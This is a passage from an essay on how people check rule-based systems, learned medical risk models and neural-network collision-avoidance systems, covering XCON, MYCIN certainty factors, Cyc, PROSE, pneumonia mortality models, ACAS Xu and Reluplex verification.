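At that rate, people were changing about 60 rules a week. The team of experts had needed nearly 60 hours to review 50 orders in 1979, so the results of a repeat test would have been out of date almost as soon as they finished it. Soloway and colleagues found that XCON performed satisfactorily but had become harder and harder to change.

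Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the upkeep a "nightmare" and give one of the main reasons. A rule stated its conditions and its action, but usually nothing recorded its role in the larger program. A maintainer could understand every word of a rule and still not know why it was there, as Clancey had also found in MYCIN. XCON therefore met only one of the four requirements for verification reasonably well, which was that its parts should have a known meaning. It met this requirement more for single conditions than for whole rules.

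Digital responded with RIME, a new rule language designed to make rules easier to change again, and set out to write XCON's successor in it. The company also worked out how to divide the rules into modules, so that each maintainer could specialise in one part of the product range. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential while Digital was still writing it, so their assessment could not cover how well it held up after years of use.

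Yen and colleagues took a similar idea further in a language called CLASP. Each rule names an operation. A rule about a car might call for displaying the car's status when the driver's door opens. Separate methods define how to do that, one by warning of low tyre pressure and another by warning of low brake fluid. For each operation, the author specifies whether the program should run every method that applies, only the most specific, or one the author prefers. A reviewer could then see in the text the order of precedence that my two-rule example left to the interpreter.

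CLASP also determines automatically which of two methods is more specific. This requires matching the variables in one against those in the other, and the number of possible matchings grows exponentially with the number of variables. Yen and colleagues had to add several steps that rule out most matchings in advance. They illustrate the benefits with a simple example, much smaller than a system of 6,200 rules.

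### Two rules that cannot be judged separately

XCON's difficulties came from the order in which rules ran. Rules that carry degrees of belief, as MYCIN's did, can depend on one another even when order doesn't matter. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (written in 1986 and posted online in 2013), Heckerman and Horvitz examine the common claim that a rule can be added or deleted without modifying the others. They distinguish syntactic modularity, which means that the program still runs after the change, from semantic modularity, which means that the remaining rules are still as valid as before. The rule that parallel lines do not intersect has both, since no later addition can make it false.

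For uncertain rules they use a story by Kim and Pearl. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that she can hear a burglar alarm from his house. He remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and on the drive home he hears a radio report of an earthquake. Two natural rules are:

*IF the alarm sounds, THEN there is a burglary.*

*IF the alarm sounds, THEN there is an earthquake.*

Each rule needs a certainty factor. *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) gives an example in which a phone call reporting an alarm supports burglary at 0.8 if there has been no earthquake report, but only at 0.1 if there has, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. The burglary rule can hold only one number, so a reviewer who sees that rule alone cannot tell whether 0.8 is right, however much they know about burglaries.

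A second example shows exactly where the failure comes from. One jar holds a black and a white jelly bean, another two white ones, and a third two black ones. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw a bean, put it back and draw again. How strongly a black bean supports the hypothesis that you have the mixed jar depends on the ratio

λ = p(black | mixed) / p(black | not mixed).

The right certainty factor for the rule *IF the bean is black, THEN the jar is mixed* depends on what you have already drawn. On the first draw, the top of the fraction is ½. A jar that isn't mixed is equally likely to be all white or all black, so the bottom is also ½. The ratio is 1, which means a black bean is no evidence either way, and the certainty factor should be 0. If you have already drawn a white bean, the only unmixed jar you could be holding is the all-white one. The bottom of the fraction is then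 0, a black bean proves that the jar is mixed, and the certainty factor should be 1.

Heckerman and Horvitz report that a fixed number per rule cannot properly represent several pieces of evidence that bear on three or more hypotheses when only one of them can be true. Medical diagnosis usually involves this situation, as when MYCIN listed eight candidates for one organism. Buchanan and Shortliffe had conceded that many of MYCIN's rules were not independent in this sense.

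People can force such cases into rules by writing one for each combination of evidence. But if Mr Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues. Heckerman and Horvitz preferred belief networks, another name for Bayesian networks, in which a table gives the probability of the alarm for each of the four combinations of burglary and earthquake. A missing link between two variables is an explicit statement that one does not directly affect the other, which an expert can confirm or reject. The expert has to supply more probabilities and the computer has to do more work, although usually no more than the equivalent rules would require.

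They say that rules held with certainty are modular, but the 1987 paper adds the condition that new information never overturns an earlier conclusion. XCON's rules carried no degrees of belief, but they changed and deleted facts in working memory all the time, so XCON fell outside the modular case for a different reason than MYCIN did.

### Parnas and missile defence

How much these problems mattered depended on the job. In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation. One explains why he did not expect artificial intelligence research to help build reliable military software. Rushby quoted his complaint about programs that grow by a rule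 for each unhandled case. The complaint closely fits XCON's history, since McDermott added rules whenever an expert found a mistake.

Most of what Parnas says in the opening essays applies to all software. He argues that in an analogue machine, small changes in the input cause small changes in the output, so engineers can test a few points and trust the range between them. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and testing a few of them gives no such assurance about the rest. Dividing a program into small modules helps because people can analyse each one completely, but the modules can still interact in unexpected ways. He also doubts that mathematical proof would make the project work, because the formulas that describe a program are often harder to understand than the program itself.

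He also pointed out that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions, and that military programs became reliable through repairs in the field. Missile defence would allow neither. This is a stronger objection to a program like XCON than any complaint about its rules. Digital could tolerate problem reports on 40 percent of orders because an editor looked at each diagram and a factory could wait for a part. Without the editor and the repeated corrections, Digital would have been relying on a program that had only passed a test on 50 cases.

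### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that a computer could reason with. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million rules and other statements, nearly 4,000 times as many as XCON. A person who read one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 23 years to read them all, so nobody could have checked Cyc by reading it.

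A program would have had to do the checking, but two requirements of the design conflicted. People must be able to state whatever they need to in the system's language, and the system must reach common conclusions efficiently, yet more expressive languages typically make inference slower. *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction* traces this conflict to a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Hayes. The proposed solution is to use different languages for the two purposes, so that people write statements at an expressive upper level and the program reasons at a lower level built for speed.

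This makes the system faster, but someone has to show that the fast version means the same as what people wrote. If the fast methods find some conclusions and miss others, a reader of the upper level knows what follows logically but not what the system will answer.

The case for trusting Cyc rests on its explanations. Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that a system of this kind can show every step behind a conclusion, and that people can audit where each piece of knowledge came from. Lenat had led the project for decades and was not a neutral judge, but this is a real advantage over language models, whose answers come with no such record. Like MYCIN's HOW command, though, Cyc's explanations let someone check a conclusion only after the system has reached it. An auditor who has approved a thousand of them still does not know what Cyc will conclude in the next case, or which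 relevant statement it will fail to use.

### Saying less so that a program can check more

Other builders accepted that expressive power conflicts with speed and chose a less expressive language. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), describe PROSE, which configured AT&T's telephone equipment in roughly the way XCON configured computers. They knew XCON's history and had its maintenance costs in mind.

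PROSE kept its product knowledge in C-Classic, a description logic. In a description logic, people define kinds of things and the limits on their properties, and the program works out which definitions fall under which others, without anyone writing the order in which to try them. C-Classic's designers left out "not" and the full form of "or", partly to keep the reasoning feasible. Each "or" can double the number of cases a checker has to consider. Without "not" and a full "or", the program can compare two descriptions largely part by part.

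In AT&T's equipment, signal packs and monitoring packs shared the seven slots on one kind of shelf. PROSE's knowledge base therefore limited the number of signal packs to 7 minus the number of monitoring packs. If a customer asked for six signal packs and two monitoring packs, PROSE would find a contradiction, because two monitoring packs left room for only five signal packs. PROSE applied the same knowledge to configurations that customers had drawn up by hand, so it could check a design as well as produce one.

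C-Classic also checked the knowledge base itself for contradictions, finding many when a developer compiled a change and others during testing. Wright and colleagues compare this to a programming language that rejects a number where the program needs a word, and say it improved maintenance and output. Product experts could follow the definitions with little training, so when developers read through the code with an expert, they also verified the product knowledge. These are the builders' own judgments, without error counts to support them, but PROSE was generating real factory orders.

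The restrictions had exceptions. The slot limit needs arithmetic, which C-Classic handled through a "computed rule", one of several ways to call ordinary C code. A program can run such code on a given order, but it cannot in general determine what the code would do on all orders. Each of these features therefore restored some expressive power but reduced how much could be checked.

AT&T's products also changed about as fast as Digital's, in some cases by 40 to 50 percent a year. The trouble that rapid product changes caused XCON therefore came from the business and would have arisen with any method. The program also could not check whether a definition was right. Some of the limits followed from the shape of the equipment, but marketing staff had imposed others, and only someone who knew the product could say whether those still applied.

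## Pneumonia risk prediction: a more accurate network that doctors did not use

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. They tried readable and unreadable models on the same patients, so their results can show what is lost when the method changes but the task stays the same. MYCIN and XCON don't allow this comparison, because nobody trained a neural network to do either system's job on the same cases. All of the pneumonia models, including the rule-based ones, came from data rather than from interviews with specialists.

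### Eight methods and 14,199 patients

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults treated in 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. Clinical experts chose 46 facts that doctors could know early on, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results, chest X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The team built its models from 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom about 11 percent had died.

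The eight methods included logistic regression, a rule learner and a neural network. Logistic regression, a standard tool in medical statistics, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

The rule learner produced rules such as:

*IF age is below 23 AND blood oxygen is above 47.5, THEN the patient is at low risk.*

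When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains why the team could not choose rules for accuracy alone. The most accurate set was right about 90 percent of the time, but it called 99 percent of patients low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The team therefore made the program count a missed death as worse than a false alarm. When a missed death counted 30 times as much, the rules called 35 percent of patients low-risk, and 1 percent of those patients died, which was about the death rate the project's doctors would accept.

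Cooper and colleagues used each of the eight models to select a given share of patients as likely survivors, from 10 to 60 percent, and counted how many of those selected had died. At every level, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of one another. The network was among the best, but its lead over logistic regression was not statistically significant. The team estimated that a future study would need at least 27,000 patients to establish that any of the other models differed from logistic regression, and more than two million for some comparisons.

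### How far ahead the network was

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, later described a bigger lead for neural networks in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and colleagues. The paper compares models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Caruana and his colleagues report that neural networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the 14,199 patients, and 0.86 against 0.77 on a second dataset.

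The second pair of figures, 0.77 and 0.86, matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The study followed 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and its models predicted severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. The best model averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each and scored 0.863. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on 1,601 patients, but 0.829 when trained on only 800 of them. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the way the program selected its inputs caused the drop. The best readable model, a set of 35 learned rules, scored 0.851, which was only about 0.01 below the networks and not significantly worse. Most of the gap between 0.77 and 0.86 therefore comes from one poorly fitted regression.

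### The asthma rule

On one of the datasets, the rule learner learned a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the general population. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatics the treatment that had lowered their risk.

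Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care. The model could meet its specification, which was to predict who would die under the care they actually received. Treating that as a prediction of who would be safe at home was a failure of validation.

Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption openly in 1997, writing that their method required a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital to have a very low chance of dying at home too. They could not test this, because their records covered only hospital patients, and assigning seriously ill people to home treatment at random would have been unethical. The 2005 study relied on the same assumption. Its network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, and only five of those 394 had a bad outcome. But 132 of them had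 been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. An estimated national saving of about $1.5 billion a year rested on the assumption that they would have done just as well.

### Why the doctors did not get the network

The team planned a clinical trial, and the networks were strong candidates because of their accuracy. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have too. Caruana and colleagues report no direct test of this, although it would have been simple to change the asthma entry in each record from "no" to "yes" and check whether the predicted risk fell.

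The team could also have repaired the networks, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining them without asthmatic patients. But it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned that might need repair. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical case. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. Reading a model can reveal a problem like this even if nobody thought to test for it.

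The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the pattern was in a single negative weight, which someone could change to zero or a positive number. In a network like the one from 1997, the asthma input normally feeds all eight hidden units, and its effect through each one depends on the patient's other inputs, so asthma could raise the predicted risk for one patient and lower it for another.

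This account comes from a member of the project writing about twenty years later, and the 1997 evaluation does not mention the asthma rule. If the account is accurate, the team went against the usual pattern in the move to neural networks and gave up some measured accuracy to keep a model that people could inspect. Caruana (2017) takes the same position in slides for a talk, arguing that even a model trained on a million patients that scored 0.95 on test data would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

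### One curve for each input

By 2015 there was a readable model that seemed to give up very little accuracy. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which replaces each fixed weight in logistic regression with a curve. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. The constant β₀ sets the average risk, each fⱼ is a curve that shows what one input adds, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map that shows what a pair adds. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs, and the program kept the ten that improved the predictions most.

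A reader can work out a prediction by hand. The baseline is about −2.2, a risk of 10 percent. The curve for age gives −0.27 for patients under 50, zero at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and every other term is zero, an 86-year-old scores −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of about 30 percent. A 40-year-old with the same fever has a risk of about 19 percent.

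Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct one another) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
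| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The team did not rerun the old networks, but with a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression, those networks would score roughly 0.86, about the same as the additive model. Much of the additive model's lead came from its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54, and when the team gave the additive model the same ranges, its score fell by about 0.01.

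The asthma pattern appeared again, as a graph in which having asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can delete that term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The team adjusted every term to average zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not change the average prediction.

A doctor who makes this edit has to choose the new value by judgment, because the data contain no asthmatics treated at home. Asthma also affects the prediction through another input, which counts how many of ten chronic conditions, including asthma, a patient has. Verifying that asthma never lowers the predicted risk would therefore also require checking that input's curve and any pair that involves either input. This check is still short, and it covers every possible patient.

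The curves also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like the asthmatics, received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had no data between 40 and 120 because the database recorded every normal or missing value as zero. The researchers of the 1990s also had readable models but did not recognise the lung-disease and chest-pain patterns, perhaps partly because their rule sets for the 14,199 patients contained between 90 and 427 rules, which is a lot to read carefully.

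### Whether accuracy has to cost readability

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a leading critic of the idea that an accurate model has to be unreadable. In 2019 she and Joanna Radin published "Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?" Jessica recounts in a statistics blog post, *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, how the two entered a competition on explaining an unreadable model and realised that a simpler, readable one could do the task.

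The post quotes another writer on the blog, Keith, who explains why this should happen often with tabular data, where each column has a meaning of its own. Many different models may come close to the lowest possible error on such data, as the statistician Leo Breiman suggested in 2001. If so, some of them are probably simple. Keith describes a practical test based on later research. If several different methods do about equally well on the same data, there is a good chance that an accurate readable model exists. The pneumonia data pass this test, since all eight methods came within a percentage point of one another. Similarly, a commenter on the post found that logistic regression did as well as boosted trees at predicting which electricity poles might start fires.

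Keith concedes that simple models still perform worse in some applications. The pneumonia comparisons include no methods newer than 2015, so a newer one might be meaningfully more accurate than the simple models.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, challenges the other half of the argument, that models such as logistic regression are readable. He distinguishes between being able to follow a whole model at once and being able to understand each of its parts. He shares Muehlhauser's doubt about size, since a very large linear model or rule list can be harder to follow as a whole than a small neural network. The pneumonia project supports this, as its largest rule set had 1,040 conditions while the network had about 600 weights. The rules are still easier to understand part by part.

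Even a single part of a model can mislead. Lipton points out that a model might link flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also cover old age, infancy and weak immunity. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that their curves describe correlations and can change shape when someone adds or removes another input. Their model for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms, so they explained it one patient at a time, showing the six terms that raised each person's risk most. A doctor can use those terms to judge one prediction, but not to check the whole model.

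Lipton also warns against giving up predictive power too easily, since choosing a less accurate model because doctors can read and trust it today could lead to worse care in the long run. In the pneumonia project, any such harm was probably small, because the readable models were nearly as accurate as the network.

### Pictures and sentences

The additive model worked because each input meant something by itself, which is not true of images or language. A reader would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. Adding pairs does not solve this, because even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 1.2 billion pairs, and no two pixels are enough to identify an object such as a dog.

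Lipton describes a way around this, which is to first turn the raw data into more useful inputs. He cites his own work on medical records over time, where linear models came close to neural networks only with inputs so heavily processed that they no longer had an obvious meaning, which made the linear models hard to interpret too.

In language, word order matters too. "The patient has asthma, not pneumonia" and "The patient has pneumonia, not asthma" contain the same words, so a model that adds up one score per word gives both sentences the same total. To tell them apart, a model has to work out which disease the "not" applies to. A neural network can learn to do this from examples.

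## Aircraft collision avoidance: from written logic to tables to neural networks

The inputs to an aircraft collision avoidance system are physical quantities such as distance, speed and heading, each with its own meaning, like age and temperature in the pneumonia models. Engineers can also state exactly what the system must prevent, and both facts help with verification. Engineers have built these systems as written logic, as tables calculated by a computer and, experimentally, as neural networks, so we can compare what people could check in each case.

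### Written logic in TCAS II

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is required on large commercial aircraft worldwide. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and, if one comes too close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. People wrote its logic by hand, at first in pseudocode, halfway between English and a programming language. A group at the University of California, Irvine, then reverse-engineered a formal requirements document from the pseudocode.

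The group used its own Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), which describes a system as a set of states and the exact conditions for moving between them. In much simplified form, another aircraft counts as ordinary traffic until its distance, closing speed and altitude meet certain conditions, and then it counts as a threat. In *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) present the document as evidence that aviation experts can review a formal specification without being computer scientists or mathematicians. The document was about 400 pages long, according to a set of slides called *TCAS specification*, and the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted it as the official version.

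Experts could check the specification by reading it. Researchers also translated a large part of a preliminary version for a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach and reports any that breaks a stated property. Abdul-Baki, Baldwin and Rudel (1999), who worked for a separate company, describe how they independently verified and validated the finished software with tests based on the specification.

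These checks compared the document with stated properties, and the software with the document. They did not prove that aircraft following the advice would never collide. Such a proof would also require assumptions about how pilots respond and how the other aircraft flies. Because the Irvine group derived the document from existing pseudocode, it recorded what the logic did, and experts still had to judge whether the logic was right.

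### A table that nobody wrote

ACAS X is a family of systems developed to succeed TCAS II. Its developers write a model of how the aircraft may move and a set of penalties, high for a collision and low for an unnecessary alert. A program then calculates the best advice for each situation, so the developers do not write rules for when to climb or turn. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, so its task differs slightly from that of TCAS II.

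The calculation, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of an encounter. It gives every situation s and possible advisory a a score:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, or a penalty if negative. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum is over all possible next situations, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. The program can work out the scores for earlier situations from those for later ones. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

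The table for turns uses seven quantities, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The table stores a score for each advisory at 120 million grid points, which makes 600 million numbers, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Engineers had already made the table about 180 times smaller by removing points in areas where the scores changed smoothly.

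Nobody wrote these scores, and a person would learn little from reading them. As with Thompson's chess table, much of the readability had therefore gone before anyone brought in a neural network. People could still read the model and the costs, but the advice was calculated from them, not written down as it was in TCAS II.

The table is finite, however, so some checks are easy. To find out whether it ever gives "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, a program can look up every relevant entry, covering at most 120 million situations. Values between the grid points need no separate check, because the system uses the nearest point. Looking up entries this way would not cover everything the system does, because ACAS Xu allows for imperfect sensors by considering several possible situations at once and averaging their scores.

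Engineers relied mainly on simulation to assess whether aircraft would collide. They simulated 1.5 million encounters based on a statistical model of how aircraft fly, and compared the risk of collision with and without the system. Another team applied formal methods to an ACAS X table to look for regions where collisions could not occur.

### From 600 million numbers to 600,000

The two-gigabyte table was too large for the avionics hardware that regulators had already certified, though a modern computer could easily hold it. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues looked for a way to shrink the table. They estimate that a version below 120 megabytes would fit on the certified hardware.

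Simple methods failed to reproduce the table accurately. Linear regression made errors about as large as the normal spread of the scores, and decision trees of up to 100 megabytes still recommended a different advisory from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network needed 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size.

A network trained to match the table's scores as closely as possible can still choose a different advisory, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can swap them. With ordinary training, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors that could change which advisory came first, and agreement rose to between 90 and 94 percent.

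The network also did better than the table on most measures in simulation. The paper attributes this to the network smoothing out the jumps between grid points. But the network sometimes gives different advice from the table, so a property checked in the table may not hold in the network.

A later version uses 45 smaller, faster networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs. That makes 13,305 weights and biases per network and 598,725 in all, again about 2.4 megabytes. The engineers had avoided the cost of certifying new hardware, but someone now had to show that the networks were safe.

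### Proving something about a network

A program could check the table entry by entry. The network also accepts every value between the grid points, so a program that checks it has to analyze whole ranges of inputs at once.

A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged when the sum is positive (the unit is active) and outputs zero when the sum is negative (the unit is inactive). Both operations are linear, so if no unit changes state, the whole network is a single linear function and is easy to analyse, but units that can switch between states make the analysis difficult.

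Take a tiny network that computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose someone wants to prove that y is never more than 2.

The quickest method follows the range of each value through the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but does not prove the property. The first unit reaches 2 only if x₂ is −1, and the second only if x₂ is 1, so they cannot both output 2 at once. The method misses this because it treats the units separately, ignoring that they share their inputs.

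A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, so this method keeps some of the connection between the units, but 3 is still too high.

Splitting the problem by the state of each unit gives the exact answer.

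| First unit | Second unit | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

Every possible input falls into one of these cases, so y is never more than 2. It reaches 2, for instance, when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

A program can often avoid some of the cases. If the first unit is inactive, it contributes nothing, and the simple range for the second unit shows that y is at most 2. The last two rows therefore need no separate treatment, and three cases are enough. Verification tools do the same on a large scale. They start with a bound that is quick to compute and split into cases only where that bound is too loose.

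A unit is undecided if its sum can be positive for some inputs in the range and negative for others. Each undecided unit can double the number of linear cases, so N of them can produce up to 2ᴺ. A single ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it can have at most 2³⁰⁰ cases.

### Reluplex and ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. Here, a solution is an input that violates the property, and running the network confirms the violation.

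Their proof shows that a network can encode a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a ReLU unit can evaluate the clause "A or B or C":

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. The network uses 1 − c for "not C". It adds the results for all n clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the total can reach n. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A quick method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

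This result describes the worst case, which is no easier for rule bases, because a set of rules with yes-or-no conditions can encode the same puzzle. The result alone therefore does not show that networks are harder to verify than symbolic systems.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property. For each ReLU unit it keeps one variable for the sum that goes in and another for the output, and at first it doesn't require the two to satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs the mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. As it searches, it also narrows the range of each variable, which often determines whether other units are active or inactive. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about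 a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds for the whole input range.

Earlier tools made for this purpose could handle only about 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
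| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Violated in 35 networks; proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks each | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
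| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated in 1 network | 11 hours |

The other three properties, each for one network, also held, and the proofs took between 5.5 and 50 hours.

People still had to decide what the two kinds of violation meant. For property 8, the network's output differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain it. For property 2, they concluded that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even if it was to turn and the intruder is now far away. The fault was in the specification for property 2, just as some of the "missing" rules that the ONCOCIN checker reported were not really missing.

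The proofs are also vulnerable to rounding error. Reluplex rounds its numbers, as most software does, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the error regularly and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee the results.

### Collisions that the proofs missed

Each of the ten properties concerns a network's output at a single moment, and none is stated in terms of collisions. Whether the aircraft collides depends on a series of advisories and on how it moves after each one. A network could satisfy property 3 by advising a left turn one second and a right turn the next, and the aircraft might still fly into the intruder.

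Bak and Tran (2022) examined the whole sequence of advisories in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. This is closed-loop verification, because each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which determines the next advisory. Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed.

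They worked backwards from unsafe situations, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no time left before losing vertical separation. They divided these situations into 1,267,200 groups and calculated, one second at a time, which earlier situations could have led to each group. To keep the number of possibilities finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. If a path led back to where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, and the system was not yet active, they had found a failure in the rounded system. They then replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

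It usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that was unsafe in the original system too. In one, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In a more worrying one, a faster intruder was approaching from behind. The aircraft was already moving out of its path and would have been safe without the system, but the networks turned it back.

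A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong right" as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input is a likely cause of the failure.

Simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions and found an average of 17 unsafe encounters per batch for aircraft at the same altitude. For aircraft approaching each other vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one in every 14 batches. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no unsafe case had the aircraft with the system flying faster than 453 feet per second, but working backwards found one at 882 feet per second.

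They could prove safety only for a narrower task. The proof, which took 32 minutes, showed that the rounded version is safe if the aircraft with the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a failure in the original networks.

These networks were early prototypes, and the study did not test the table they imitate, so some of the failures may have come from the table. The first encounter, for example, might have ended safely if the system had a longer range, which the networks do not determine. The study therefore shows that the proofs about single outputs were too weak to establish safety, but it does not show that compression caused every failure.

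Rounding the inputs could also make networks easier to verify. A network that receives only rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so a program can run it on every possible input, whatever the network's size or internal design. Bak and Tran suggest that this could appeal to certifiers, usually with a small loss of performance. Testing every input works for a handful of physical quantities, but not for images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and even if each were only on or off, there would be 2³⁰⁷² possible images.

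### Adversarial examples and small changes

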